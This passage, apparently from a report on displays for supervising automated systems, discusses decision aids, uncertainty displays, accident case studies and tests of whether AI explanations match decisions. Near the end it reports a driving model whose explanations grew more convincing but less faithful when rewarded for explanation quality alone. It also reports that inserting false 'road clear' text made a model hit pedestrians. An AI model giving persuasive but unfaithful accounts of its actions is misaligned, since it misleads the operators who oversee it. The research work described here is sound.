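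The earlier research, *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance* (Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020), also included two experiments, and the aid in the second already took the navigation rules into account, which weakens the comparison further. People's preference for advice that agreed with the rules was particularly strong in that experiment. The 2025 paper is also inconsistent about whether safety improved. Its discussion of the first experiment concludes that ships passed further apart than in the earlier research, but its general discussion reports no such gain.

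In the first experiment, students followed the aid almost as often when it recommended the wrong turn (68% of the time) as when it recommended the correct one (72%). Knowing which factors the aid considered may have made its unusual advice seem reasonable, but those factors did not indicate when the aid had made a mistake.

The second experiment was a better test because it compared two groups directly. Fifty-six students did almost the same task, and about half also saw a confidence percentage with each recommendation. Both groups received the same advice and a similar explanation of the three factors. This time the aid was wrong in eight of the 32 trials that required a turn. All its mistakes were on medium and hard trials, where the choice between turning left and right made less difference to the distance between the ships.

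| Difficulty | Confidence shown | Advice correct | Advice followed, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 9 of 9 trials | 80.6% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 8 of 11 trials | 73.4% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 7 of 12 trials | 64.3% |

The confidence ratings brought no measurable benefit. Students who saw them followed 76.2% of correct recommendations to turn, compared with 74.5% among those who didn't, and 60.6% of wrong recommendations, compared with 51.3%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the ratings did not significantly change trust or the distance between ships. However, the researchers calculated that the data on wrong recommendations supported "no effect" only about twice as strongly as an effect, so the ratings could have done some harm that the experiment was too small to detect.

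The ratings may explain part of this result. Higher ratings went with better advice, but the ratings spanned only 15 percentage points, while actual accuracy ranged from 58% to 100%. The ratings were too high on hard trials and too low on easy ones. A student who saw a rating of 78% had no way of knowing that the aid was always right at ratings like that.

The students also had little reason to act on the aid's confidence ratings. Every rating was above 50%, so none was reason enough by itself to reject the advice. If a ship must turn left or right and the aid is 65% sure of left, left is still the better choice unless the person has good grounds to disagree. The students probably struggled to judge the turns themselves on hard trials, where the aid was least confident.

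Pharmer and colleagues had expected people to rely on the aid more when the problem was harder, but both groups relied on it less. They suggest that students learned from their scores that the aid made more mistakes on hard trials, so they trusted it less on those trials. If so, the students without ratings had learned much of the information the ratings were meant to provide.

### Why uncertainty displays helped some drivers

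Drivers have benefited more clearly from a display that helped them decide whether to look up from another task. *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) tested 34 people in a simulator on a 20-minute motorway drive at 70 miles per hour. The car drove itself while they did a visual search task on a tablet. Fog made the automation less reliable, and for some participants the instrument panel showed this as a heartbeat that rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as visibility fell. The panel also flashed red for half a second whenever the rate increased. Near the end, in thick fog, the car signalled the driver to take over seven seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle.

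Drivers with the heartbeat display took over more safely. At the closest point, they were 2.77 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.64 seconds for drivers without it, and they swerved less sharply. They did not react significantly faster, so the benefit probably came from knowing more about the road before the takeover request. As the fog thickened, they had shifted some of their attention from the tablet to the road and come to trust the car less. Drivers without the display could see the same fog through the windscreen, but their trust did not change with visibility.

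The display also had drawbacks. Drivers who had it reported more effort and solved fewer search tasks, even in clear weather. They spent about 12% of their time before the takeover request looking at the heartbeat, and many disliked having to keep checking it.

Simpler signals have helped too. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, found that a symbol for uncertainty gave drivers more time before a collision when the automation failed. Kunze and colleagues describe the symbol as a schematic uncertain face. They also describe an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which drivers shown seven bars in the instrument panel spent longer on other tasks and still took over faster. Trust rose with the face but fell with the bars.

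These drivers could act on a vague warning. When the displayed heartbeat speeds up, the driver can put down the tablet and watch the road without knowing what is wrong. The ship's navigator had to choose a direction, and a low confidence rating didn't show which way to turn. The drivers' displays also covered a wide range, and in the heartbeat experiment the rate followed visibility exactly. A real car might fail to detect its own uncertainty, and a calm heartbeat would then make the driver less ready.

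Even a vague warning can fail if people can ignore it. Gerber and colleagues asked 215 people to watch short documentaries on a head-up display, which projects images into the driver's forward view, during a simulated 14-minute automated drive. One group saw bars beside the video that grew and changed from green to red as the situation became more uncertain. For a second group, the words "check environment" replaced the video at moments of high uncertainty. A third group had both, and a fourth had only the video.

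| Display | Average time looking at the video area |
|---|---|
| Video only | 473 seconds |
| Bars | 512 seconds |
| Interruptions | 376 seconds |
| Bars and interruptions | 355 seconds |

With the bars alone, people spent slightly more time looking at the video, but the increase was not statistically significant. Interruptions reduced that time, even while the video was playing normally, and people rated the system as equally usable with or without them. The interruptions changed where people looked, but the experiment does not show that people would have driven more safely, because nobody had to take control of the car and the groups were equally good at spotting special signs along the road.

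The timing of a warning may also matter. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025), in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, gave 60 online participants an alert about uncertainty before some takeover requests. Participants rated those scenarios higher for preparedness and for how much notice they had, but these ratings don't measure whether they would have driven better.

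Showing uncertainty to people who supervise military vehicles and robots has helped in some experiments and added little in others. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, found that adding uncertainty to the interface did not further increase operators' trust. This result is not a reason to omit uncertainty, because accurate information about weak advice should sometimes lower trust.

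A remote assistant's screen may need to show a robot's uncertainty differently before and after the assistant opens that robot's feed. If the uncertainty rises while the assistant is helping another robot, a brief alert in the assistant's current view may be enough. Once the feed is open, the source of the doubt is more useful than "65% confident". With a message such as "May be plastic sheet; check whether it moves", the assistant would know what to look for in the camera picture.

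## Showing control mode, equipment state and the age of data

Operators know that a prediction may be wrong, but they are less likely to doubt a lamp, a ship's position on a map or the setting of a lever, because these look like facts. In three well-documented accidents, displays and controls of this kind misled trained crews or left out something they needed to know. The first happened in 1979 and none involved a self-driving car, but a remote assistant's status panel can fail in the same ways.

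### A lamp that showed a command

On March 28, 1979, pressure rose in a reactor's cooling system at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed but failed to close when the pressure fell, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A lamp in the control room showed only that a signal to close had been sent to the valve.

According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the operators took the lamp to mean that the valve had closed, and did not heed other signs that it was open. The water level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the system's pressure, and they worried that the whole system was filling up, so they cut the emergency pumps' flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. For long periods, much of the reactor core was above the water, and the fuel overheated. The commission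 concluded that leaving the pumps running would have prevented the damage to the core, even with the valve stuck open.

The President's Commission found that the plant had added the lamp after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. The lamp was technically accurate, but the operators misread it as meaning "closed", which was the natural reading. Reminding operators what the lamp meant would have been a weak remedy, because the lamp could not show that the valve had stuck.

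Other evidence was hard to use. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators couldn't suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, several instruments went off their scales, and the alarm printer fell more than an hour behind. The emergency procedure for a stuck valve didn't state that water would keep escaping unless the operators closed a second valve. In 1977, operators at another plant had also interfered with the emergency pumps after a relief valve stuck open, but nobody had told other power companies what to do differently. The President's Commission concluded that the operators' mistakes had made the accident serious but did not consider them its fundamental cause, although other investigations blamed "operator error".

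After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drew up an action plan. One item called on plants to show the position of their relief and safety valves in the control room, according to the NRC's summary, *Task IID Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*.

### Showing commands and measurements separately

The same ambiguity can arise on a delivery robot's status panel. "Brake on" might mean that the software has commanded the brake to engage, or that a sensor has confirmed that it engaged. If the brake fails on a slope, the assistant can see what is wrong from a message such as "Brake commanded; wheels turning at 0.3 metres per second".

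Measuring a part's effect as well as its position often helps. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, evaluated sensors that attach to the outside of a valve or its pipe and pick up the noise of escaping steam. A valve that makes this noise is open, regardless of its control signal. Similarly, a robot's wheel speed is better evidence that it is standing still than its brake position is.

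These measurements need extra equipment, which can also fail. The US Department of Energy warns in *Checking Remote Position Indicators* (1993) that a fault in a sensor, its wiring or the display can make a light show the wrong valve position, and that some of these faults have gone unnoticed for a long time. The department therefore prefers someone to check the valve in person. A remote assistant can't do that, but may be able to check the camera picture.

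A company also has to decide whether to keep operating when a sensor fails. The operating limits for one reactor, published by the NRC, allow staff to continue without the pressure switches that indicate valve position if they can work out the position from other readings, including the temperature in the discharge pipe. In *Regulatory Relaxation for the Post Accident SRV Position Indication System* (2004), the BWR Owners' Group, an industry group, reviewed the benefits of a separate system for showing valve position and asked for the rules to be loosened. A robot company could face a similar choice between withdrawing a robot and relying on less direct evidence.

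Showing a command and a measurement for every part would nearly double the size of the status panel. A designer can avoid most of that growth by showing only the measured state while the two agree, and adding the command as a warning when they don't. The warning needs a short delay because parts take time to move. If a brake normally engages in 0.4 seconds, a warning after 0.1 seconds would appear at every stop. A one-second delay would prevent that, but a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel 1.5 metres before the assistant learned of a real failure. If the sensor itself stops working, the panel should show "unknown" instead of keeping the last reading.

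### An estimated position that looked like a measured one

*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a different failure. The cruise ship left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on June 9, 1995. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's speed and heading. The estimate did not account for the wind and current pushing the ship sideways.

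At about 10:25 p.m. the next day, the *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, 17 nautical miles west of where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The receiver had given a warning when it lost the satellite signal, but it was easy to miss. A series of chirps lasted one second, and then the small screen showed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", which meant that the receiver had no valid satellite position. These letters were much smaller than the normal status information, and the coordinates looked the same as before. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers spent most of their watch. They knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they hadn't seen them during the voyage.

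The main console did not change, and its map continued to show the ship close to its planned route. The receiver's own screen was accurate, but the officers relied on the map, which was wrong.

The receiver also sent the autopilot a signal marking its positions as invalid. But a different company had made the autopilot, and its designers had not programmed it to check that signal. They expected a receiver without satellite data to send blank fields or a position that stopped changing. The receiver's designers assumed that other equipment would check the signal. The industry's data standard had no agreed way to identify dead reckoning from this type of receiver, so the autopilot did not warn the officers that the positions were invalid.

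### Checks that depended on the same data

The autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded a loud alarm if this was more than 200 metres from the receiver's position. When the receiver switched to dead reckoning, it used the same compass and speed data as the autopilot. The two positions agreed almost exactly, so the alarm did not sound as the real error grew to 17 miles.

The officers had some reason to trust the alarm's silence, because it had usually sounded during earlier, brief losses of satellite signal, which the crew called "chopping". The NTSB concluded that they had come to rely on the alarm instead of checking the receiver. The researchers Wiener and Curry had called this habit "primary/backup inversion" in 1980, meaning that people treat a backup warning as their main source of information.

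The captain also required his officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. They used coordinates from the same receiver, so the chart agreed with the map and both were wrong. The ship had a second navigation system, Loran-C, which used radio signals from land and gave the correct position at the grounding site. One officer testified that he compared the two systems about five hours before the accident and found them only a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with how far the ship must have drifted by then. The investigators found that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the systems.

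The officers also had warnings from outside the ship. The chief officer saw an object on radar where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The object was probably another buoy about 15 miles to the west, but glare from the setting sun kept him from checking by eye. The second officer never saw the next buoy, but told the captain that he had, partly because the GPS showed the ship on course. When lookouts later reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead, the second officer took no action. The depth alarm was set to zero, the setting used in port. At its usual setting of three metres, it might have warned him as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

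The NTSB attributed the accident to the officers' overreliance on automation, poor training by the cruise line, deficient equipment and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act. A better display might not have made him respond to the lookouts, but it would have given every officer on the earlier watches a chance to find the fault while the ship was still in deep water.

### Marking estimates and choosing a threshold

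An estimated position should look different from a measured one wherever it appears. On a delivery robot's map, for example, the marker could become hollow, with a label such as "Estimated; last satellite fix 2 min 10 s ago". A circle could grow around it as the likely error increased. The operator would then know that the position was uncertain and how long the error had been building up. However, operators would have another symbol to learn, and the circle might cover useful parts of the map.

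Equipment must also pass on the fact that a value is an estimate. The NTSB recommended that standards bodies provide an explicit way to indicate dead reckoning. It also wanted shipowners to have the whole installation analysed for possible failures, because each device had worked largely as its own designers intended. Because testing the receiver alone would not be enough, developers of robot software could disconnect the satellite antenna during a test and check whether the marker on the assistant's screen changes.

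Another recommendation was to compare positions from independent receivers and alert the crew when they disagreed. Choosing how much disagreement to allow is difficult. Near Bermuda, officers expected GPS and Loran-C to differ by half a mile to a mile even when both were working, so a 200-metre limit would have set off the alarm almost constantly.

A limit of two nautical miles would have been more practical. The ship drifted 17 miles in about 33 hours, or roughly half a mile per hour. If the drift was steady and Loran-C was wrong by no more than a mile, the difference would have passed two miles after two to six hours, depending on the direction of that error. Even the later alarm would have come more than a day before the grounding. A pavement robot needs a much tighter limit because an error of two metres could put it in the road, so its operators would have to accept more false alarms.

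### Making a change of mode hard to miss

The receiver changed mode when it began estimating positions. "Mode confusion" means believing a system is in one mode when it is in another. The NTSB gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed into a mountainside while approaching Strasbourg in January 1992. The French investigation found that the pilots had intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but had entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. The two settings looked almost identical on the display. At 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent would be only about 820 feet per minute, a quarter of the rate they entered.

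A remote operator's steering wheel could cause similar confusion if the operator can use it either to advise the software or to control the vehicle directly. The main camera view should therefore show the current mode, as reported by the vehicle, and the screen should look clearly different in each mode. If the screen changes to "remote driving" as soon as the operator presses a button, it shows only that the command was sent, as the lamp at Three Mile Island did.

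Changes that the operator did not request need a stronger signal. The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver supported a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The NTSB recommended that critical alarms continue until someone silences them. Such an alarm would have alerted the crew shortly after the ship left Bermuda.

But alarms that sound too often lose their effect. The crew had seen "DR" and "SOL" many times during chopping, and the NTSB suggested they may have learned to pay little attention to them. For someone supervising 21 delivery robots, two brief signal losses per robot per hour would mean 42 alarms an hour, on top of about one request for help every minute. If each alarm took five seconds to silence, the operator would lose three and a half minutes an hour, plus the time it took to get back to the interrupted task.

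A delay can remove many of these alarms. Chopping generally lasted a few minutes, so an alarm set to sound after ten minutes without satellite data would not have sounded for most of it. On the accident voyage, it would still have sounded about 33 hours before the grounding. Ten minutes would be far too long for a robot near traffic. The screen could immediately mark the robot's position as estimated, then sound an alarm when the likely error became large enough to affect the robot's next move.

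Silencing an alarm should not change anything else. Officers on the *Royal Majesty* had discovered by trial and error that if they acknowledged the position alarm during chopping without first switching the autopilot to another mode, the autopilot accepted the bad position and the map jumped. A remote assistant who presses "OK" to stop a noise should not also be approving the robot's new position or path.

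### One lever with two functions

A Predator B drone patrolling the border for US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona, at about 3:50 a.m. on April 25, 2006. It came down within 100 yards of a house, but nobody on the ground was hurt. A contractor's pilot sat at one console, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from another. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes the consoles as nearly identical, but the same lever did different things on each.

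| Lever position | On the pilot's console | On the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel valve open | Camera iris opens |
| Middle | Fuel valve closed; engine stops | Camera iris locked |
| Back | Propeller blades turn edge-on to the wind | Camera iris closes |

When the pilot's console froze during the flight, the pilot transferred control to the camera console. A checklist told him to match the levers on the two consoles first, but he didn't consult it. He said that he had been in a hurry, according to *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006* on the aviation safety website SKYbrary. The lever on the camera console had been locking the camera's iris and was in the middle position, its usual setting. After the transfer, the lever controlled the engine, and the middle position shut off the fuel.

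The pilot noticed that the drone was losing height, but he didn't know why. The camera console's main display did not normally include engine data, because the camera operator didn't need it. A lower screen showed the engine's condition, but among several other highlighted warnings that were not ordered by priority. The same tone sounded for every fault. SKYbrary reports that a technician heard it and thought the drone had lost its satellite link.

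The pilot also couldn't tell whether the second console had frozen. Recorded data later showed that the console was working, and that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised the problem. Instead, he sent the drone onto the route meant for lost contact. Without engine power, it glided too low for its radio link to reach it.

The NTSB listed the main causes as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor who should have been in the control room. The pilot had 519 hours on an earlier Predator, which had no such lever, but only 27 on this model. Still, the design deserves much of the blame, because people are most likely to make this mistake when a console has just failed, and a checklist is a poor defence against that. In 2004, the engine of a similar Coast Guard drone had also stopped after a switch between consoles, although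 that crew restarted it.

### Comparing controls before a handover

After the crash, the operators of the programme considered a change that would block a transfer of control while the lever positions did not match. The NTSB couldn't judge whether it would work because the agency and manufacturer had not released the details. It recommended a broader change to the system so that the engine could not be shut down by accident. It also recommended distinct warnings of engine failures and frozen consoles, ranked by urgency, and a backup pilot or equivalent help.

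The same comparison would be useful in remote driving. Suppose a car has stopped with its front wheels turned left, while the steering wheel on the operator's desk is straight. If control passes to the desk immediately, the car's wheels may suddenly straighten. Before the transfer, the screen could show both angles and an instruction to turn the steering wheel until they match.

This takes time, and a complete block could be dangerous if the first console has failed and nobody else is controlling the vehicle. The failed console may also be unable to transmit its lever positions. It would be safer to compare the new controls with the settings the vehicle is using. The screen should show each mismatch and how to fix it, such as "Move fuel lever forward", so the operator doesn't have to search for it. Meanwhile, the drone could keep its engine running, and a road vehicle could slow down or remain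 stopped.

Alternatively, the vehicle can keep each existing setting until the operator moves the matching control to that position. The transfer can then happen immediately, but for a few seconds the lever on the desk does not match the vehicle's setting, and the screen would have to show the mismatch. Separate levers for the engine and camera would remove this conflict, but the console would be larger and operators would have more controls to learn.

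### Frozen screens and the age of data

The system displayed no message to identify a frozen console. The NTSB explains that a pilot might notice a freeze only because some values were updating more slowly than expected. The drone's consoles had frozen nine times in the previous three months, including twice before take-off that day. Staff restarted the equipment but never found the cause.

A number can also stay the same because nothing has changed, so operators cannot tell from its appearance alone whether it is current. An automatic log on the *Royal Majesty* repeatedly recorded a speed of 12.7 knots from soon after departure until the ship reached Boston, even while it was stuck on the shoal.

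A screen can expose this fault by showing when the vehicle took its last valid reading. The age counter should start when the camera or other sensor takes the reading. If it starts when the data reach the workstation, a picture delayed by the network will look newer than it is. The vehicle and workstation therefore need synchronised clocks. The age counter should also run separately from the software that draws the picture, so that one fault cannot freeze both.

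How old a reading can be depends on how fast it changes and how much error the operator can accept:

**Oldest useful reading = acceptable error ÷ rate of change**

The figures below are illustrative values for the delivery robot.

| Reading | Rate of change | Acceptable error | Oldest useful reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's position | 1.4 metres per second | 0.5 metres | 0.36 seconds |
| Robot's position on the route map | 1.5 metres per second | 3 metres | 2 seconds |
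| Battery charge | 10 percentage points per hour | 2 percentage points | 12 minutes |

A single "connected" light can't cover all three, because a robot may send its battery level promptly while its video is frozen.

Showing an age beside every value would clutter the screen. With eight values for each of 21 robots, an operator would have 168 changing numbers to look at. The screen could instead show the age of the video at all times and mark other readings only when they pass their limits. Old pictures could turn grey and carry a label such as "12 seconds old", which would preserve the view of the street while warning the operator not to judge anyone's movement from it. However, grey pictures are harder to see. If the limit is too strict for the local network, they may be grey for much of the shift. Relaxing the limit would only hide the delay, so the company would have to improve the connection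 or restrict what operators may do over it.

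## Checking that an explanation matches the system's decision

A sensor can confirm that a brake has engaged but not why the vehicle stopped, so operators have to rely on a drawing, a heat map or a sentence for the reason. Any of these can look right without matching the computation behind the decision. A developer can check the match by changing the input or the model and rerunning the same moment. Operators can't do that during a shift, so the developer needs to do it before the explanation reaches their screen.

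### Where an explanation comes from

A screen can show a detailed street scene that the planner never used. This can happen with an end-to-end model if the developer trains an extra component to list objects for the screen. Suppose this component detects a cyclist and draws a box, but the part of the model that plans the path has missed the cyclist. The box marks a real cyclist, but it misleads the operator, who will expect the car to leave the cyclist room.

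The picture would look the same if the planning part had also detected the cyclist, so operators depend on the manufacturer to explain which software supplies the drawing. An assurance that the screen shows "what the car sees" is not enough. Operators need to know whether the path could change if a given box disappeared from that software's output. The delivery robot's message "Free width 0.55 m; required width 0.80 m" is faithful if the display copies the two numbers that the planner compared.

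Heat maps colour the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced the model's output. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) describes three common ways to make them. One of these, guided backpropagation, produces maps that seem to highlight mostly edges. A simple edge-detecting filter that has nothing to do with driving would draw the same outline of a lorry, so the outline isn't good evidence that the lorry made a car steer, even though it looks like a sensible explanation.

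A written reason can also come from a process separate from the one that plans the vehicle's path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, describes designs that produce text and a path from the same visual features, without making the path explicitly depend on the text. Developers have a practical motive to use these designs, because long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving.

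### Making a heat map for steering

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is one of the most popular heat map methods. Researchers usually apply it to models that classify images, but it also works for models that predict a steering angle.

A convolutional neural network passes a camera picture through layers of filters. Its last convolutional layer produces a set of channels. Each channel is a coarse grid, *A*, that records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the picture. Later layers turn these grids into a steering angle, *y*, with positive numbers meaning left. The heat map takes four steps:

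1. **Gradients.** For every cell in every channel, calculate how much the steering angle would change if that cell's value rose slightly. This is the gradient, ∂*y*/∂*A*.
2. **Channel weights.** Average the gradients across each channel to get one weight, *w*, for that channel.
3. **Weighted sum.** Multiply each channel by its weight, then add the channels together cell by cell.
4. **Removal of negative values.** Replace every negative total with zero.

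**Heat map = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)**

Suppose a network has two channels of four cells each. The gradients in channel 1 are 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, so its weight is 0.5. In channel 2 they are −0.2, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.2, so its weight is −0.3.

| Part of the picture | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 3 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Upper right | 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
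| Lower left | 0 | 2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Lower right | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The display stretches this grid over the camera picture and colours the lower right most strongly. If a parked van is there, an operator will probably conclude that the car is steering left to avoid it.

Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes in the network's features, so they don't show what the system would decide if a whole van were removed. The map is also coarse. A 14-by-14 grid on a picture 1,400 pixels wide gives patches 100 pixels across, and one patch could contain both a distant pedestrian and a signpost.

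Removing the negative values causes a further problem for steering. It makes sense in an animal classifier, when the question is what supports the answer "cat", but in a steering model the negative cells are those that push the car to the right. The upper left cell above pushes right more strongly than the upper right cell pushes left, but the map leaves it blank. If a car goes straight because leftward and rightward influences cancel out, the map will show only the leftward one. A designer can fix this by making a second map for −*y* and drawing it in another colour.

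Many newer models produce a path instead of a single steering angle, so the developer must also choose which number to explain. A map explaining the car's sideways position after three seconds may differ from one explaining its speed, so the screen should show which number the map explains.

### Randomising the model's weights

One easy check is to replace the model's learned weights with random numbers and regenerate the heat map from the same picture. The randomised model has lost everything it learned, including how to drive, so if the map still neatly outlines the van, the outline must come from the picture or the heat-map method.

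In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues popularised testing an explanation method by randomising the network and seeing whether the maps change. Grad-CAM's maps changed, but some widely used methods, including guided backpropagation, kept producing similar outlines after the researchers had randomised much of the network.

A method that fails this test should not be used on an operator's screen. Passing proves little, because the test only requires the map to change when the model does, and a map could do that while highlighting the wrong object every time.

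Developers can also score heat maps with mathematical measures. Kares and colleagues measured several properties, including faithfulness, and found that guided backpropagation had the most favourable scores overall, but Grad-CAM did more to help people judge the model. They also cite research in which different measures of the same property disagreed, so a company that quotes a single "faithfulness score" should explain what it measured.

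### Hiding the highlighted region

A more direct test is to hide the highlighted part of the picture and see whether the decision changes. Kim and Canny (2017) did this for steering in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*. They trained a network with an attention mechanism, which weights each region of the picture before passing it on. The bright regions in the resulting map were only candidates for what influenced the steering, because the network might receive information from a region without using it.

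Kim and Canny therefore added a filtering step. According to *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023), they sampled points from the attention map, grouped them into clusters and outlined each cluster. They then masked each outlined area in the original picture and measured how the network's predictions changed. On three datasets totalling 16 hours of driving, they found that the network relied on various features that human drivers also use, and that adding attention did not make its steering worse.

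The filtering matters more than the resemblance to human drivers, because a map can highlight sensible objects that had no effect on the decision. Attention maps also aren't always sensible. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reports that ordinary attention in another driving network, ChauffeurNet, produced "vague and verbose" maps and did not make the network easier to interpret.

Suppose the delivery robot plans from camera pictures alone and its screen shows "Stopped for pedestrian". A heat map highlights the man with the pushchair, who is still 12 metres beyond the pallet. In a hiding test, a developer replays the recorded moment, hides one thing in the pictures at a time, and notes how far forward the robot plans to be after one, two and three seconds.

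| Hidden | Planned position (metres) | Average change (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 0, 0 | – |
| Man with pushchair | 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Piece of garden wall, same size as the man | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Plastic sheet | 1.2, 2.4, 3.6 | 2.4 |

Hiding the man has no more effect than hiding a piece of wall, so the small change probably comes from altering any part of the picture. Hiding the plastic sheet makes the robot go through the gap. The heat map and the sentence both identify the same wrong cause.

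Hiding one thing at a time can miss a cause, though. If the man had been standing in the gap, he and the sheet would each have blocked the way, so hiding only one of them would have changed nothing. The developer would have to hide both to discover that either was enough to stop the robot.

### How hiding can mislead

The developer has to fill the hidden area with something, and the fill can affect the result. Street scenes used to train a model probably don't include a grey rectangle floating above a pavement. If the model treated a rectangle over the plastic sheet as a wall, the robot would stay where it was, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the sheet didn't matter. A rectangle over an irrelevant litter bin might make the robot swerve, which would make the bin look important.

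Hiding a patch of the same size elsewhere, as in the example, helps reveal such effects. A better approach is to erase the object and fill in a realistic background. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compared three programs for doing this. Five people rated how realistic the results looked, how completely the object was removed, and whether the rest of the picture was intact. The best program averaged 4.61 out of 5, and the others averaged 3.65 and 3.40.

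The winner was especially good at removing shadows, reflections and glare, which can reveal that an object used to be there. The researchers also checked the final pictures and threw out failures, such as one where the vehicle was gone but the red glow of its tail lights remained on the road.

Removing an object takes a lot of work because it has to disappear from every camera that shows it and every frame the model uses. For one model, removing 157 objects took 1,332 separate masks. A robot with lidar would need matching changes to its lidar points. A picture that looks natural to five people may still contain traces that a neural network responds to, so a small change in the path is still weak evidence.

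### How a driving model writes its reasons

Several recent driving models, called vision-language-action models, generate a written explanation before they produce a path. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes how one of these models connects the explanation to the path.

The model receives camera pictures and the car's recent movements, and generates a short explanation piece by piece. A second component then produces a path for the next 6.4 seconds, using stored intermediate results from the pictures, the movements and the explanation. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 for the explanation. The second component can use the explanation when producing the path, but the design doesn't guarantee that it will, because it can also take what it needs from the pictures.

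The explanations used for training are another reason for caution. NVIDIA prepared 700,000 video clips with explanations written by human annotators or by AI models such as GPT-5. The writers could see what the driver did next, but could cite only causes visible beforehand. The model therefore learned to explain someone else's driving as an observer would, and this stage of training did not explicitly require its explanations to match its own planned path.

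NVIDIA then tried to improve the match between explanation and path by rewarding the model during further training. An AI critic graded each explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference. Separately, rules converted the path into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and checked whether those actions agreed with the explanation. The results below are for a small version of the model.

| What the further training rewarded | Explanation grade (0–5) | Agreement between text and path (0–1) |
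|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| Good explanations | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Good explanations and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 |
| Good explanations, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 |

When NVIDIA rewarded its driving model only for the quality of its explanations, the explanations improved but matched the path less often. A team that judged explanations only by reading them would have preferred this version to the original, and its operators would have received more convincing but less accurate accounts of the path. Rewarding agreement fixed this by NVIDIA's own measure, but that measure relies on much the same kind of check as the reward. According to Manalu and colleagues, the released version of Alpamayo-R1 did not have this further training, but its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, did.

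### Agreement is not the same as cause

A car's written explanation can match its planned path simply because both are based on the same images. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) argue that a faithful explanation must match the path, but that this is not enough. They also require that changing the text change the path accordingly. If a developer replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car should plan a right turn, even though the images suggest going straight.

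The researchers, who include NVIDIA staff, also compared 200 pairs of explanations from Alpamayo models before and after further training. The models' paths often improved even when their explanations stayed the same or got worse. Better driving is therefore poor evidence of better explanations, though the text may still have influenced the paths.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Uber AV Labs tested three models in the CARLA driving simulator. ORION had the highest agreement between its text and its actions, at 74% to 100% depending on the situation, but they found that this agreement had no meaningful cause.

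The researchers then took an explanation that ORION had produced while braking and inserted it throughout a drive along an empty road. The distance that ORION planned to cover in three seconds fell at 81.9% of the time steps, by an average of 0.44 metres. When they shuffled the words into nonsense, it fell at 81.4% of the steps, by an average of 0.43 metres. A string that repeated the word "depicts" had almost twice the effect, at 0.85 metres. The text influenced the planned path, but its meaning didn't seem to matter. An operator who read the explanation would have learned nothing reliable about why the car slowed down.

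In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, inserted text changed the car's path as the text's meaning suggested, even though the model's own text and actions often disagreed close to an obstacle. They disagreed partly because the car braked early and the text still included instructions to slow down after the car had almost stopped. When the researchers inserted text about a car ahead on an empty road, Alpamayo 1.5 travelled 20.1 metres less than normal in 5.9 seconds. Reinserting the model's own text changed nothing, so the insertion itself did not cause the effect.

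Text that influences the path can also make a car less safe. The researchers placed real obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text telling Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear. Without the false text, it always stopped. With the text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. It still stopped for a parked car every time, apparently because the car was too conspicuous for the text to override. A false statement is therefore an urgent warning when the explanation is faithful, whereas the statement's meaning might not affect ORION's path.

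NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo models on real footage, which looks different from CARLA's graphics. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this difference probably made the models rely more on text, so these effects are upper limits.

### Changing the reason on real footage

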